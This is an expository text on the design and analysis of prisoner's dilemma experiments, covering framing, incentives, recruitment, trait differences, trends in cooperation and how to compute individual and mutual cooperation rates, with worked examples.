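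If about half the players would otherwise cooperate, a d of 0.32 corresponds to a difference of roughly 16 percentage points in the cooperation rate. This estimate is a better starting point than the overall average when planning an experiment with one-shot games. For rewards, the evidence does not rule out an effect of zero.

Incentives had larger effects in studies where people had to pay to use them. For punishment, d was 0.78 when it was costly and 0.52 when it was free. For reward, d was 0.97 when it was costly and 0.32 when it was free. Balliet and colleagues suggest that paying for an incentive signals real concern for the group. The size of the fine made little difference, with d at 0.87 when a point spent on punishment removed one point and 0.84 when it removed three. This similarity suggests that punishment may work partly by expressing disapproval, though only five effects came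 from studies with the smaller fine.

### The name of the game

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) varied only the name of a prisoner's dilemma. About two thirds of players cooperated in the first round when it was called the "Community Game", compared with about one third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Dormitory advisers had nominated the students as likely cooperators or likely defectors, but these nominations did not predict who cooperated.

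These players knew they would play several rounds with the same partner. Some may have cooperated to encourage their partner to do the same, so the first-round difference could be smaller in a one-shot game.

The game's name might make people value cooperation more, which would raise w, or expect more cooperation from their partner, which would raise q. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, separated these two effects by changing what players had to guess. In a one-shot game with simultaneous choices, people cooperated more in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when players moved one after the other or when only one player could choose an action.

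Second movers already know what the first mover chose, so if the name made people want to cooperate, it should still have affected them. The results therefore suggest that the name changed beliefs about what others would do, although a small effect on preferences could have gone unnoticed. They also fit the earlier example of self-fulfilling expectations, since a name that everyone sees can tip a group of conditional cooperators toward cooperation or defection.

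Experimenters usually avoid such cues by calling the options X and Y or 1 and 2. The words for the other player may matter too, since "partner" sounds friendlier than "opponent". Players still form expectations when the wording is neutral, but they have less reason to form the same ones. For comparing treatments, identical wording across them matters more than perfectly neutral wording.

### Making players decide quickly

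Some psychologists argue that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they stop to think. In everyday life, people usually meet again and can reward or punish each other, so cooperation becomes a habit. A player with time to reflect may notice that a one-shot game offers no such rewards. If this is right, a tight deadline should increase cooperation.

A meta-analysis of 82 experiments with 29,315 participants tested this claim using only one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with simultaneous choices. The experiments made people rely on intuition by putting them under time pressure, tiring them, giving them a second mental task or asking them to recall an intuitive decision. On average, these methods raised cooperation by 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 6 in a 2016 meta-analysis by the psychologist David Rand.

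Even this small effect depended on six experiments in which people were told to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without those six, the estimate was 1 point and not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The estimate for time pressure alone was 0.6 points. Telling people to follow their emotions is also a poor test of intuition, because it may suggest that they should be generous.

Supporters of the idea object that many participants miss the deadline, which dilutes the effect. Rand's higher estimate excluded these participants. But people who answer in time may differ from those who do not, so excluding the slow ones undoes the random assignment. Experiments in which more participants met the deadline also did not find noticeably larger effects.

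The evidence does not rule out a very small effect of intuition. Detecting a difference of 1 point with 80% power would take about 50,000 participants, far more than an ordinary experiment has. An experimenter can therefore choose a time limit that keeps the session moving, with little concern about changing the average cooperation rate. The limit should still give players enough time to read the payoff table.

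### Live or delayed partners

In a laboratory, partners usually choose at about the same time and see the result immediately. Many online experiments collect everyone's choices first and match the players later. Delayed matching might make the partner seem less real, and waiting for the result might make people more anxious about being exploited.

Evans, Kogler and Sleegers (2021) tested both possibilities in *No effects of synchronicity in online social dilemma experiments*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected data. They recruited 1,238 people to play one game with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0 points. One group chose before having a partner and learned the result a week later. A second had a partner from the start but also waited a week, and a third had a live partner and saw the result immediately.

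Neither change had a significant effect. If about half the players cooperate, the estimates imply that having a partner from the start lowered cooperation by about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 12 to a rise of 3). Immediate results lowered it by an estimated 1 point (from a fall of 9 to a rise of 6). The experiment rules out large increases from live play, but not differences of a few points.

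Evans and colleagues asked players how much it had felt like interacting with a real person. The average answer was 5.5 out of 10, with no significant differences between the groups, even though only some players had a live partner. Live matching was still practical, since 98% of those who needed a partner got one, after an average wait of about 10 seconds.

Delayed matching also helps in a series of one-shot games. If players make all their choices before seeing any results, no choice can influence a later partner, so the experimenter does not need a turnpike. But players then learn nothing from their earlier games. An experimenter who wants them to gain experience has to match them as they play, or at least show them results between games.

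## Recruiting the players: differences between people and populations

Two experimenters who use the same payoffs, matching and instructions can still measure different cooperation rates if they recruit different people. Players differ in how much they value cooperating and in what they expect of a partner, and a small difference in expectations can have a large effect. Suppose two groups play the Iowa game and everyone has w = 250, so players cooperate if they think their partner is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate. If people in one group put that probability at 0.7 and people in the other put it at 0.6, everyone in the first group cooperates and nobody in the second does.

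### Students and online workers

Gächter and colleagues gave the same eight games to students in Nottingham and to workers on Mechanical Turk.

| | Students | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 22 | 34 |
| Women | 60% | 50% |
| Cooperative choices in eight games | 2.96 | 3.91 |
| Always defected | 25% | 17% |
| Always cooperated | 8% | 13% |
| Dropped out | 2% | 24% |

The students cooperated in 37% of games and the workers in 49%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). The workers also expected more cooperation from their partners, which may explain part of the gap.

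Age could explain another part. Among the workers, cooperation was about 0.6 percentage points higher for each additional year of age. The workers were 11 years older than the students on average, so age might account for 7 of the 12 points, though the data are consistent with anything from about zero to 13 points.

Students and the general population differed less in how they responded to the payoffs than in how often they cooperated. Students are therefore more useful for measuring the effect of a treatment than for estimating how often people in general cooperate.

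Samples are also hard to compare if they play different numbers of games. The workers who played one game cooperated 55% of the time, about 6 points more than those who played eight. But those who played eight cooperated about 1.4 points less with each further game, which would produce a gap of about 5 points even between identical groups.

### Players who drop out

The rates in the table cover only the people who finished. The software warned anyone who had been inactive for 30 seconds and removed them if they did not respond within another 30. If the workers who dropped out were unusually selfish, the 49% rate is too high for the full group of 160 recruits.

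Drop-out could explain the whole gap between the workers and the students only if all 39 workers who dropped out would have defected in every game. The 121 who finished made about 473 cooperative choices, so the average for all 160 would then have been 473/160 = 2.96, the same as the students' average. If the missing workers had cooperated in every game, the average would have been 4.91. If they had chosen at random, as inattentive people might, it would have been 3.93, almost the same as the reported figure.

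Drop-out can also affect the people who stay. The instructions explained that a player whose partner left would receive one of the four payoffs at random, whatever the player had chosen. Someone who thinks the partner has a 24% chance of leaving therefore expects to lose 24% less money by cooperating. In the warm-glow model, the satisfaction w does not change, so more people should cooperate. This could have raised the workers' cooperation rate if they expected more drop-out than the students did.

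### Caring about the other player's payoff

Before the prisoner's dilemma, Ghidoni and colleagues had their 218 players divide money between themselves and an anonymous person. They used these choices to estimate the weight each player puts on the other person's payoff when ahead (ρ) and when behind (σ). A player with ρ = 0.3 who is ahead values an outcome at 70% of his or her own payoff plus 30% of the other person's.

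Their game has payoffs T = 210, R = 150, P = 68 and S = 30. With these weights, defecting against a cooperator is worth 210(1 − ρ) + 30ρ = 210 − 180ρ and mutual cooperation is worth 150, so a player who expects the partner to cooperate should also cooperate if ρ is above 1/3. Cooperating with a defector is worth 30 + 180σ and mutual defection is worth 68, so a player who expects the partner to defect should cooperate only if σ is above 0.21.

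Someone with a high ρ and a low σ is a conditional cooperator, generous when ahead but not when a partner takes advantage.

In the experiment, ρ predicted cooperation and σ did not. Players with a ρ higher by 0.1 were about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round and 4 points more likely over all ten rounds (p < 0.001 for both). The estimates for σ were close to zero. This is a little surprising because most partners defected, and σ is the weight that matters against a defector. Perhaps the players who considered cooperating were mostly those who expected their partner to cooperate too.

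Risk aversion, which Ghidoni and colleagues measured with choices between lotteries, did not predict cooperation either. Defection has the less certain payoff in this game, so cautious people may not avoid cooperating, even though they could end up with S. A defector gets either 68 or 210, a spread of 142 points, while a cooperator gets either 30 or 150, a spread of 120. Defection still always pays more against a given partner.

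The relation between risk attitudes and cooperation may depend on the game's payoffs. Gächter and colleagues describe two studies, by Au and co-authors and by Ng and Au, that compared the spread in payoffs from cooperating (R − S) with the spread from defecting (T − P). Risk-averse people cooperated more when the spread from cooperating was relatively small, and risk-seeking people did so when it was relatively large. But the temptation to defect and the gain from cooperation changed along with the spreads, so risk may not have been the only cause.

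### Gender and economics training

The Nottingham experiments do not clearly show whether cooperation differs by gender or economics training. The table shows the differences in percentage points, adjusted for other characteristics, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Sample | Women compared with men | Business and economics students compared with other students |
|---|---|---|
| 62 students, 15 games | +14 (−7 to 34) | −8 (−26 to 10) |
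| 154 students, eight games | +1 (−10 to 13) | −10 (−22 to 2) |
| 119 workers, eight games | +9 (−3 to 22) | |

All three estimates for women are positive, but none is statistically significant. *An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation* did find that women cooperated more than men in a one-shot experiment with Chinese and American university students.

The business and economics students in the eight-game experiment expected about 8 points less cooperation from their partners than other students did. They also cooperated less themselves, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5 when these expectations are held constant. Greater pessimism, rather than greater selfishness, may therefore explain part of the gap. Even a clear gap would not show that studying economics makes people defect, since less cooperative people may be more likely to choose the subject.

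An analyst who tests many traits can also find some differences by chance. With ten unrelated traits and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Students on the political left cooperated 23 points more than those who were neither left nor right, and students on the right cooperated 18 points more. Among workers, both groups cooperated less than those who were neither, but neither difference was significant. An experimenter interested in a particular trait should name it before collecting the data.

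### Why traits matter less in repeated games

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reviewed experiments in which the game ends at random. They found no robust evidence that risk aversion, economics training, altruism, gender, intelligence, patience or personality affects cooperation when selfish players can sustain it in equilibrium. They had only one study for some of these traits.

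The results differ when selfish players cannot sustain cooperation. Anna Dreber and her co-authors measured altruism with a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give another. People who gave more also cooperated more in repeated games, but only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. In Dal Bó's Los Angeles experiment, economics majors likewise cooperated less than others only when cooperation was not an equilibrium. Robert Frank and his co-authors had earlier found a difference between economics majors and other students in one-shot games.

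People may have different reasons for cooperating. Selfish players have no reason to cooperate in a one-shot game, but they may have one in a long game with the same partner. Altruists and selfish players would then make the same choices, and a measure of altruism would no longer predict who cooperates. When Dreber and her co-authors asked players about their motives, most said they mainly wanted to earn the most points in the long run.

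Experience with partners may hide differences between people. A generous player who keeps meeting defectors may stop cooperating, and a selfish player may learn that cooperating earns more. This could explain why risk aversion reduced cooperation in a study by Sabater-Grande and Georgantzis, where people played only one supergame, but not in three studies where they played several. Sabater-Grande and Georgantzis also matched people with partners of similar risk aversion, which may have contributed to the effect.

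Players still differ from one another. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that a person's first choice in a session consistently predicted their later choices, though few measured traits did. They suggest that people may differ in how they deal with uncertainty about what a partner will do.

### Intelligence and personality

Intelligence now looks like an exception to the survey's conclusion. Eugenio Proto and co-authors divided people into two groups by intelligence test score and had each group play a series of supergames. When the continuation probability was high, the groups started out equally cooperative, but only the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate. The groups did not diverge when the probability was lower.

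In work published in 2019, Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos concluded that intelligence has a large and lasting effect on cooperation when players have to weigh a short-run gain from defecting against a long-run loss. Conscientiousness and agreeableness, two of the five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly measure, had only a temporary effect. The 2014 version of the research had found no systematic effect of personality.

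These experiments compared whole groups, so people in the higher-scoring group also had higher-scoring partners. In a follow-up published in 2022, the same three researchers put people with high and low scores together. The mixed groups cooperated more overall than the separated ones. Lower-scoring players earned more than when they played among themselves, and higher-scoring players earned less. The researchers attribute these results to higher-scoring players making fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies.

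There is less reason to expect intelligence to raise cooperation in one-shot games. A player who reasons well may notice that defection is dominant, and there are no future rounds in which a player could benefit from having cooperated.

### Changes over time

Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, found that cooperation in experiments with prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games had increased slightly, although many people believe that strangers cooperate less than they used to. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society*, found a larger increase in China. The estimated rates below adjust for differences in the experiments, such as payoffs, group size and communication. The American rates come from Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*.

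| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1956–2017 | 1999–2019 |
| Studies | 511 | 254 |
| Participants | 63,342 | 29,249 |
| Estimated cooperation rate at the start | 38% | 33% |
| Estimated cooperation rate at the end | 46% | 45% |

The American trend is small compared with the effects of an experiment's design. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, letting players communicate raised cooperation about as much as a century of the trend would. It is also unclear whether the rise continued throughout the period. In one model that lets the trend change, cooperation increased from 1968 to 1999 but did not change significantly from 1999 to 2013. In a more flexible model, it did not change significantly in any of the three periods.

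Even after the adjustments, the American samples varied widely. If the average cooperation rate is 46%, the estimated variation implies that 95% of samples with the same recorded features would have underlying rates between about 20% and 74%. A 15-point gap between two published experiments is therefore weak evidence that their participants differ. The researchers may have used different instructions, recruited in different ways or made other choices that the database does not record.

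The Chinese trend is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval allows for an increase from 33% to anywhere between 36% and 53%. For more than half the Chinese samples, the researchers had to estimate the year of data collection as two years before publication. The levels also depend on the adjustments. Without them, the estimated rates are 44% in 1999 and 53% in 2019, so the similar figures of 45% and 46% at the end of the table are not evidence that the two countries are equally cooperative.

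Of the 660 American samples, 626 were student samples, and most of the Chinese participants were also students. A change among students may not reflect a change in the whole population, especially since universities now admit a larger share of young people. The American analysis found no significant difference in cooperation between student and non-student samples, but it included only samples with an average age of 18 to 28, so it could not show whether older people cooperate more. It also found no link between cooperation and the share of men in a sample, and no difference between samples of economics students and other samples. Because these comparisons are between whole samples, they could miss differences between individuals.

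People's beliefs about cooperation do not match the measured trends. Human Progress describes a survey of 628 Americans and 449 Chinese people in which respondents in both countries thought cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma was declining over time. If this pessimism were growing, it should make conditional cooperators less willing to cooperate, yet the experiments show no fall in cooperation.

### Differences between societies

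Spadaro and co-authors found no significant differences between societies across more than 1,500 cooperation studies. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, note that 85% of those studies used student samples and 80% used Western ones. The experiments also differed in many ways, including group size, payment and communication. Statistical adjustments can remove some of this variation, but the rest may hide real differences between societies.

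Experiments that use the same procedure everywhere do find differences in cooperation. Andre and colleagues describe a study by Romano and co-authors in which about 18,000 people in 42 countries played a prisoner's dilemma online, and cooperation varied systematically between countries. In the one-shot experiment with Chinese and American students, the Chinese students cooperated less. Students in two countries may differ in more than nationality, though, because universities can select them differently.

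Andre and colleagues avoided relying on student samples by adding an experiment to the Gallup World Poll, a survey of representative samples in 125 countries. Among more than 50,000 people, 69% cooperated, and national rates ranged from 28% to 92%. Countries with higher cooperation rates tended to be richer (the correlation with the logarithm of GDP per person was 0.62), but this does not show which causes the other.

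These rates are not comparable with those from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. According to Bernama, a participant got $100 for defecting and $70 for cooperating, whatever the partner did. If both cooperated, the researchers also donated $400 to a climate charity. In the players' own money, T and P are both 100 and R and S are both 70, so two cooperators earn less than two defectors, and cooperation makes sense only for someone who values the donation.

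Suppose a participant values each donated dollar at v dollars of their own and expects the partner to cooperate with probability q. Cooperating costs $30 and has an expected benefit of 400qv, so the participant should cooperate if v is above 30/(400q). At the true average of q = 0.69, valuing a donated dollar at 11 cents is enough. A country's cooperation rate may therefore be high because people trust strangers, care about the climate or trust the charity. However, Andre and colleagues find that their measure correlates with blood donation, vaccination and cooperation in related experiments, which suggests that it reflects more than attitudes to the climate.

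The same team reported results from 101,123 people in *Homo cooperans* (2026). Participants expected only 47% of others in their country to cooperate, according to the Frankfurt School, where one of the researchers works. With q = 0.47, a participant would have to value a donated dollar at 16 cents rather than 11. Correcting participants' beliefs increased cooperation. People who were more helpful, patient or willing to take risks also cooperated more. The link with risk-taking contrasts with the result from Ghidoni and colleagues' 218 players, but a much larger sample makes weaker relationships detectable, and defecting carried no risk in this game.

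## Computing each player's cooperation rate

Once the games are over, the analyst has a list of choices and wants one number for each player. Code cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. If a player played n games and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the codes for that player's own choices, the individual cooperation rate is

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n.

The sum covers all the player's games, in both roles. Partners' choices do not enter it.

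### A worked example

Here are invented data for four players who each meet the other three once. That makes six games and twelve choices.

| Round | Row player | Column player | Row choice | Column choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | Ben | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Carl | Dora | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Carl | Anna | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Dora | Ben | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Anna | Dora | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Ben | Carl | 0 | 0 |

Anna cooperated in rounds 1 and 2 and defected in round 3, so her rate is 2/3. The next table lists every player's rate and splits the choices by role.

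| | As row player | As column player | All games | Average of the two role rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 75% |
| Ben | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0% |
| Carl | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 25% |
| Dora | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 50% |
| Group | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42% |

Anna and Dora have the same rate if we pool all their games, but different rates if we average their two role rates. The two methods differ when a player has played one role more often than the other and has also cooperated more in one of them. If h is the share of games that a player played as row player,

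pooled rate − average of role rates = (h − 1/2) × (row rate − column rate).

For Anna, the difference is (2/3 − 1/2) × (50% − 100%), or about −8 percentage points. The difference is zero when h is 1/2, so an analyst using the Iowa schedule of ten games in each role doesn't have to choose between the two rates.

When players have unequal numbers of games in each role, averaging the role rates stops a role effect from favoring some players over others. But it can also give a single choice a lot of weight. Dora played only one game as row player, so that game makes up half her averaged rate. Pooling is usually better when a player has few games and the role check shows no sign of a difference.

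For the group, pooling all choices and averaging the row and column rates both give 42%, because every game contributes one row choice and one column choice. But averaging each player's row and column rates, then averaging the results across the four players, gives 37.5%, so a paper should state which calculation it used.

In the six games, both players cooperated in one (17%), only the row player in one (17%), only the column player in two (33%) and neither in two (33%).

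### Individual and mutual cooperation

The mutual cooperation rate in the example is 17%, far below the group's individual rate of 42%. An individual rate measures only a player's own choices, while a mutual rate also depends on whom the player met. Anna and Dora each cooperated twice, but one of Dora's games ended in mutual cooperation and none of Anna's did, because both of the partners she cooperated with defected.

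Kim, Jun and Nam (2026), in *A reproducible EEG hyperscanning dataset for triadic social decision-making*, calculate both measures for groups of three who played 40 rounds together. A player's individual rate is the share of rounds in which that player cooperated. A pair's mutual rate is the share in which both members did, and they add a third rate for rounds in which all three cooperated. (Their printed formula for the mutual rate names the same player twice. Anyone copying it should replace the second with the partner.)

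With two players per game, the average individual cooperation rate equals the share of games in which both players cooperate plus half the share in which exactly one does. In the last ten rounds of the Iowa experiment, that is 6.5% + 31.5%/2 = 22.25%. The same individual rate could have occurred with a mutual cooperation rate anywhere from zero, if cooperators had always met defectors, to 22.25%, if they had always met each other.

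Strangers who choose at the same time cannot coordinate, so their choices should be independent. The expected rate of mutual cooperation is then the row players' cooperation rate times the column players' rate, or 22.0% × 22.5% ≈ 5%, which is about 10 of 200 games. The Iowa students had 13 such games, a surplus that chance could easily produce.

In another experiment, the rate of mutual cooperation was even closer to what chance pairing would produce. *Prisoners and their dilemma* (Khadjavi and Lange, 2013) compared female prison inmates with students. When both players chose at the same time, 56% of the inmates and 37% of the students cooperated, according to *Study*, an article in the magazine Reason. Squaring these rates gives the mutual cooperation expected from chance pairing, which is 31% for inmates and 14% for students. The actual rates were 30% and 13%.

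The inmates' individual cooperation rate was 1.5 times the students', but their mutual cooperation rate was 2.3 times as high. If players choose independently, the ratio between two groups' mutual rates is the square of the ratio between their individual rates. A reader who sees only the mutual rates might think that inmate pairs were especially good at coordinating, when the inmates simply cooperated more often.

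The individual rate is also the one to use when only one player is a person. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played supergames against a chatbot. Without chat, the participants cooperated in 49% of rounds. The chatbot opened with cooperation in at least nine of ten supergames, so pooling its choices with theirs would have made it hard to tell how cooperative the people were.

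### Common errors

The Iowa data contain 200 games with two choices each, so the 89 cooperative choices give a cooperation rate of 22.25% (89/400). Dividing by the number of games instead of the number of choices doubles the rate to 44.5%. At least one player cooperated in 38% of games, which is a valid figure but not a cooperation rate for players.

Missed rounds can cause a similar error. In the Iowa groups of 11, each player sat out one of the 11 rounds. Someone who cooperated in all ten of their games has a rate of 100%, but dividing by the number of rounds would give 91%. Storing a missed round as 0 in the software leads to the same mistake, because 0 also means defection.

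When games are lost, researchers must also decide how to calculate the group rate. Suppose the connection fails in the last game of the invented data, between Ben and Carl. Carl's rate rises from 33% to 50%, since he cooperated in one of his two remaining games. Averaging the four individual rates, which weights every player equally, now gives 46%, while pooling the ten remaining choices, which weights every choice equally, gives 50%. The average of individual rates is more suitable for questions about people, such as how cooperative the average participant is.

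Finally, a data file may use codes other than 1 and 0. Kim and colleagues store cooperation as 1 and defection as 2, so a player who cooperated 70% of the time has an average code of 1.3. If an experiment randomizes the labels, option A is cooperation in some games and defection in others, so the analyst has to recode every choice before calculating the rate.

### What the average hides

Readers can work out each student's cooperation rate from the results Cooper and colleagues report, although the paper does not list the rates. The paper sorts the students into types and reports how often each student made a "mistake" by acting against type. For a selfish type, a mistake means cooperating, so the mistake rate is the cooperation rate. For a cooperative type, the cooperation rate is 100% minus the mistake rate. This gives the following distribution for the last ten games.

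| Individual cooperation rate | Students | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 7 | 14 |
| 30% | 9 | 27 |
| 40% | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 18 |
| 80% | 1 | 8 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| **Total** | **40** | **89** |

The mean is 89/400 = 22.25%, exactly the figure that the outcome shares give.

This mean describes the 16 students who cooperated two or three times fairly well, but not the other 24. Fourteen students defected in all ten games, making zero the most common number of cooperative choices. If all 40 students had cooperated with the same probability of 22.25% in every game, we would expect only about three to do this. Six students who cooperated at least half the time made 46% of the cooperative choices.

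Most cooperation came from students who sometimes cooperated and sometimes did not. Only one student cooperated every time, so the average cannot be explained by about a fifth of people always cooperating and everyone else always defecting. Most cooperation also came from people who mixed the two choices among those who played eight games for Gächter and colleagues.

| | Always defected | Always cooperated | Switched |
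|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa students, last ten games | 35% | 2.5% | 62.5% |
| Nottingham students, eight games | 25% | 8% | 67% |
| Online workers, eight games | 17% | 13% | 70% |

The shares of switchers are similar, but players may have switched for different reasons in each experiment. The eight games had different payoffs, so a player with stable preferences could cooperate in some and defect in others. The Iowa students faced the same payoffs every time, so their switching must have come from something else, such as what they had seen earlier partners do, a change of mind or error.

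A longer experiment will also have fewer people who always make the same choice, because each additional game is another opportunity to switch. The workers who played a single game could only have rates of 0% or 100%, so their individual rates are not comparable with those of the other groups, although their average is.

### Sorting players at the 50% line

Cooper and colleagues used the individual rates to estimate how many students were altruists. They assumed that altruists intend to cooperate and egoists intend to defect, and that both sometimes make mistakes, but less than half the time. The best guess is then that a student who cooperated in more than 50% of games is an altruist and one who cooperated in less than 50% is an egoist. A student at exactly 50% fits both types equally well.

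A student who cooperated in three of ten games could be an egoist who made three mistakes or an altruist who made seven. An egoist with a mistake rate of 30% would produce that sequence of choices with probability 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022. Since altruists err less than half the time, the best fit for an altruist is a mistake rate just under 50%, which gives a probability of about 0.0010. The egoist explanation therefore fits a little more than twice as well. For the student who cooperated four times, it fits only 1.2 times as well, so the classification is close to a guess.

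| | First ten games | Last ten games |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists (above 50%) | 15% | 12.5% |
| Egoists (below 50%) | 62.5% | 85% |
| Exactly 50% | 22.5% | 2.5% |

The number of students who count as altruists depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, five of the 40 students qualify in the last ten games. With a cutoff of 30%, 16 qualify, and if a single act of cooperation is enough, 26 do. Cooper and colleagues also give a simpler estimate of 22%, which assumes that altruists always cooperate, egoists always defect and nobody makes mistakes.

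A more serious problem is that many conditional cooperators will be counted as egoists. In the warm-glow model, someone with w = 250 cooperates only if the partner is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate. Among students who cooperated 22% of the time, such a person would have good reason to defect in every game. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they point out that an altruist's "mistake" may be a sensible response to pessimistic beliefs. The 12.5% is therefore better read as the share of students who mostly cooperated under these conditions than as the share who value cooperation.

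Cooper and colleagues tested the classification by using it to predict how often each outcome occurred. Altruists cooperated in 72% of their games and egoists in 14%. From these figures, they predicted 4.9% mutual cooperation and 60.6% mutual defection, close to the actual 6.5% and 62.0%.

This looks like good support for the two types, but the test cannot detect them. When partners meet at random, the types affect the prediction only through the average cooperation rate, which is

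0.125 × 0.72 + 0.85 × 0.14 + 0.025 × 0.50 ≈ 22%.

Squaring the unrounded average gives the predicted 4.9%. The close match supports the idea that the two players in a pair chose independently. The evidence for different types of students comes from the spread of the individual rates, since 40 identical students who each cooperated 22% of the time would lead to the same predictions.

### Cooperation after a partner's choice

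Two players can have the same cooperation rate for different reasons. One might cooperate at random in a fifth of games, while the other might cooperate mainly after meeting a cooperator. To tell them apart, an analyst can calculate two conditional rates for each player, one for games that follow a partner's cooperation and one for games that follow a partner's defection.

A player's overall cooperation rate depends on how often their partners cooperate. Suppose a player cooperates 60% of the time after a partner cooperates and 10% of the time after a partner defects. If 22% of partners cooperate, the player's overall rate will be about 0.22 × 60% + 0.78 × 10% = 21%. If 60% of partners cooperate, it will be 40%, even though the player responds to partners in the same way.

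Some players never face one of the two situations, so they have no rate for it. In the invented data, both of the partners Anna met before her last game defected, so her rate after cooperation is 0/0, which is undefined and would be wrong to record as zero. Kim and colleagues treat such rates as missing. When they compared cooperation after mutual cooperation with cooperation after mutual defection, they could use only the 17 of their 33 players who had experienced both outcomes. People in very cooperative groups were therefore more likely to be left out of the comparison.

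A general decline in cooperation can also make players appear to respond to their partners when they don't. Suppose everyone ignores their partners and cooperates with probability 0.4 in the first half of a long session and 0.2 in the second half. Players and their partners then both cooperate more in the first half. If the analyst pools the whole session, players appear to cooperate about 33% of the time after a partner cooperated and 29% after a partner defected. Comparing players within the same round avoids this problem.

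Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) went further in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner’s dilemma experiments* by measuring cooperation separately after each of the four possible results of the previous round. They had 188 people in Brussels play 100 rounds, with either a fixed partner or a new one each round. They then grouped similar players with a clustering algorithm instead of a 50% cutoff. The algorithm grouped players first by how often they had experienced each result, and then by how often they cooperated after each one.

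The first step matters because defecting against someone who has just cooperated is different from defecting against someone who has just defected. Among the players with changing partners, the algorithm found three groups by experience and 11 subgroups by response, but these were not sharply separated. On a scale where 1 means clearly distinct groups and values near zero mean overlapping ones, the three groups scored 0.42 and their subgroups averaged between 0.30 and 0.44. The algorithm divides players into groups even if they differ only by degree, so the subgroups are better seen as a summary of the data than as 11 kinds of people.

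### Letting players choose a rate

All these measures infer a player's intentions from separate choices, but an experimenter can instead ask for the rate directly. Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had 97 students in Potsdam make one decision that applied to ten anonymous partners. The payoffs were 85, 75, 30 and 25 cents. One group had to cooperate with all ten partners or with none. The other group chose how many of the ten to cooperate with, and the computer decided at random which ones.

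| | All or none | Any number from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 48 | 49 |
| Average cooperation rate | 75% | 60% |
| Average expected cooperation by others | 66% | 59% |
| Correlation between expectation and choice | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Most students who could choose an intermediate number did so, and their choices followed their expectations more closely than those of students who had to choose all or nothing. In the all-or-nothing group, the correlation between choices and expectations was not statistically significant, perhaps because such a choice cannot reflect small differences in what people expect.

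Heuer and Orland predicted that the flexible choice would raise cooperation, but the rate was 15 points lower. The evidence for this difference is weaker than their headline p-value of 0.0003 suggests. That value comes from a test that ranks all the students by their choices. Three quarters of the all-or-nothing group were at the maximum of 100%, so they would outrank most of the other group even if the two averages were equal. Comparing the averages directly gives p = 0.043, and adjusting for expectations reduces the gap to 12 points, with p = 0.098.

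A plausible explanation, suggested by one of the paper's reviewers, is that people who would like to cooperate part of the time may round up or down when they have to choose all or nothing. For example, if seven of ten players want to cooperate with 60% of their partners and the other three with 20%, the average is 48%. If everyone rounds to the nearer extreme, it rises to 70%. When cooperation is rare, rounding lowers the average. For the Iowa students, it would have fallen from 22% to between 12.5% and 15%, depending on which way the student at 50% rounded. To test the idea, the same people would have to make both kinds of decision.

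Choosing a number of partners is also slightly different from choosing a probability. A student who picks six out of ten partners will cooperate exactly six times, whereas one who cooperates with probability 0.6 in each of ten games has only a 25% chance of doing so. Asking for a number therefore keeps chance out of each student's cooperation rate.

In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) had players at Purdue University set one probability of cooperating for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Most of the players' strategies involved some randomness, but about 30% exactly matched one of three simple rules: always defect, tit for tat, or cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. Over time, players randomized less and moved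 toward these three rules.

Romero and Rosokha's data also show the risk of inferring strategies from choices. Some researchers had used a statistical method to conclude that most people follow "semi-grim", a rule that repeats the previous choice if both players made the same one, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability whichever player cooperated. When Romero and Rosokha applied that method to the choices in their own experiment, it identified semi-grim as one of the most popular strategies, even though no player had built it.

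## Choosing which rounds to count: experience, feedback and beliefs

The Iowa students cooperated in 38% of their first ten games, 22% of their last ten and 30% of all 20. We could call any of these their cooperation rate, and they differ because the students cooperated less as they gained experience.

The fall in cooperation came mostly from students who were not very cooperative to begin with. Those who cooperated in more than half their games made about 44 cooperative choices in the first ten games and 36 in the last ten. Everyone else's cooperative choices fell from about 108 to 53. Nine students cooperated exactly half the time in the first ten games, but only one did in the last ten.

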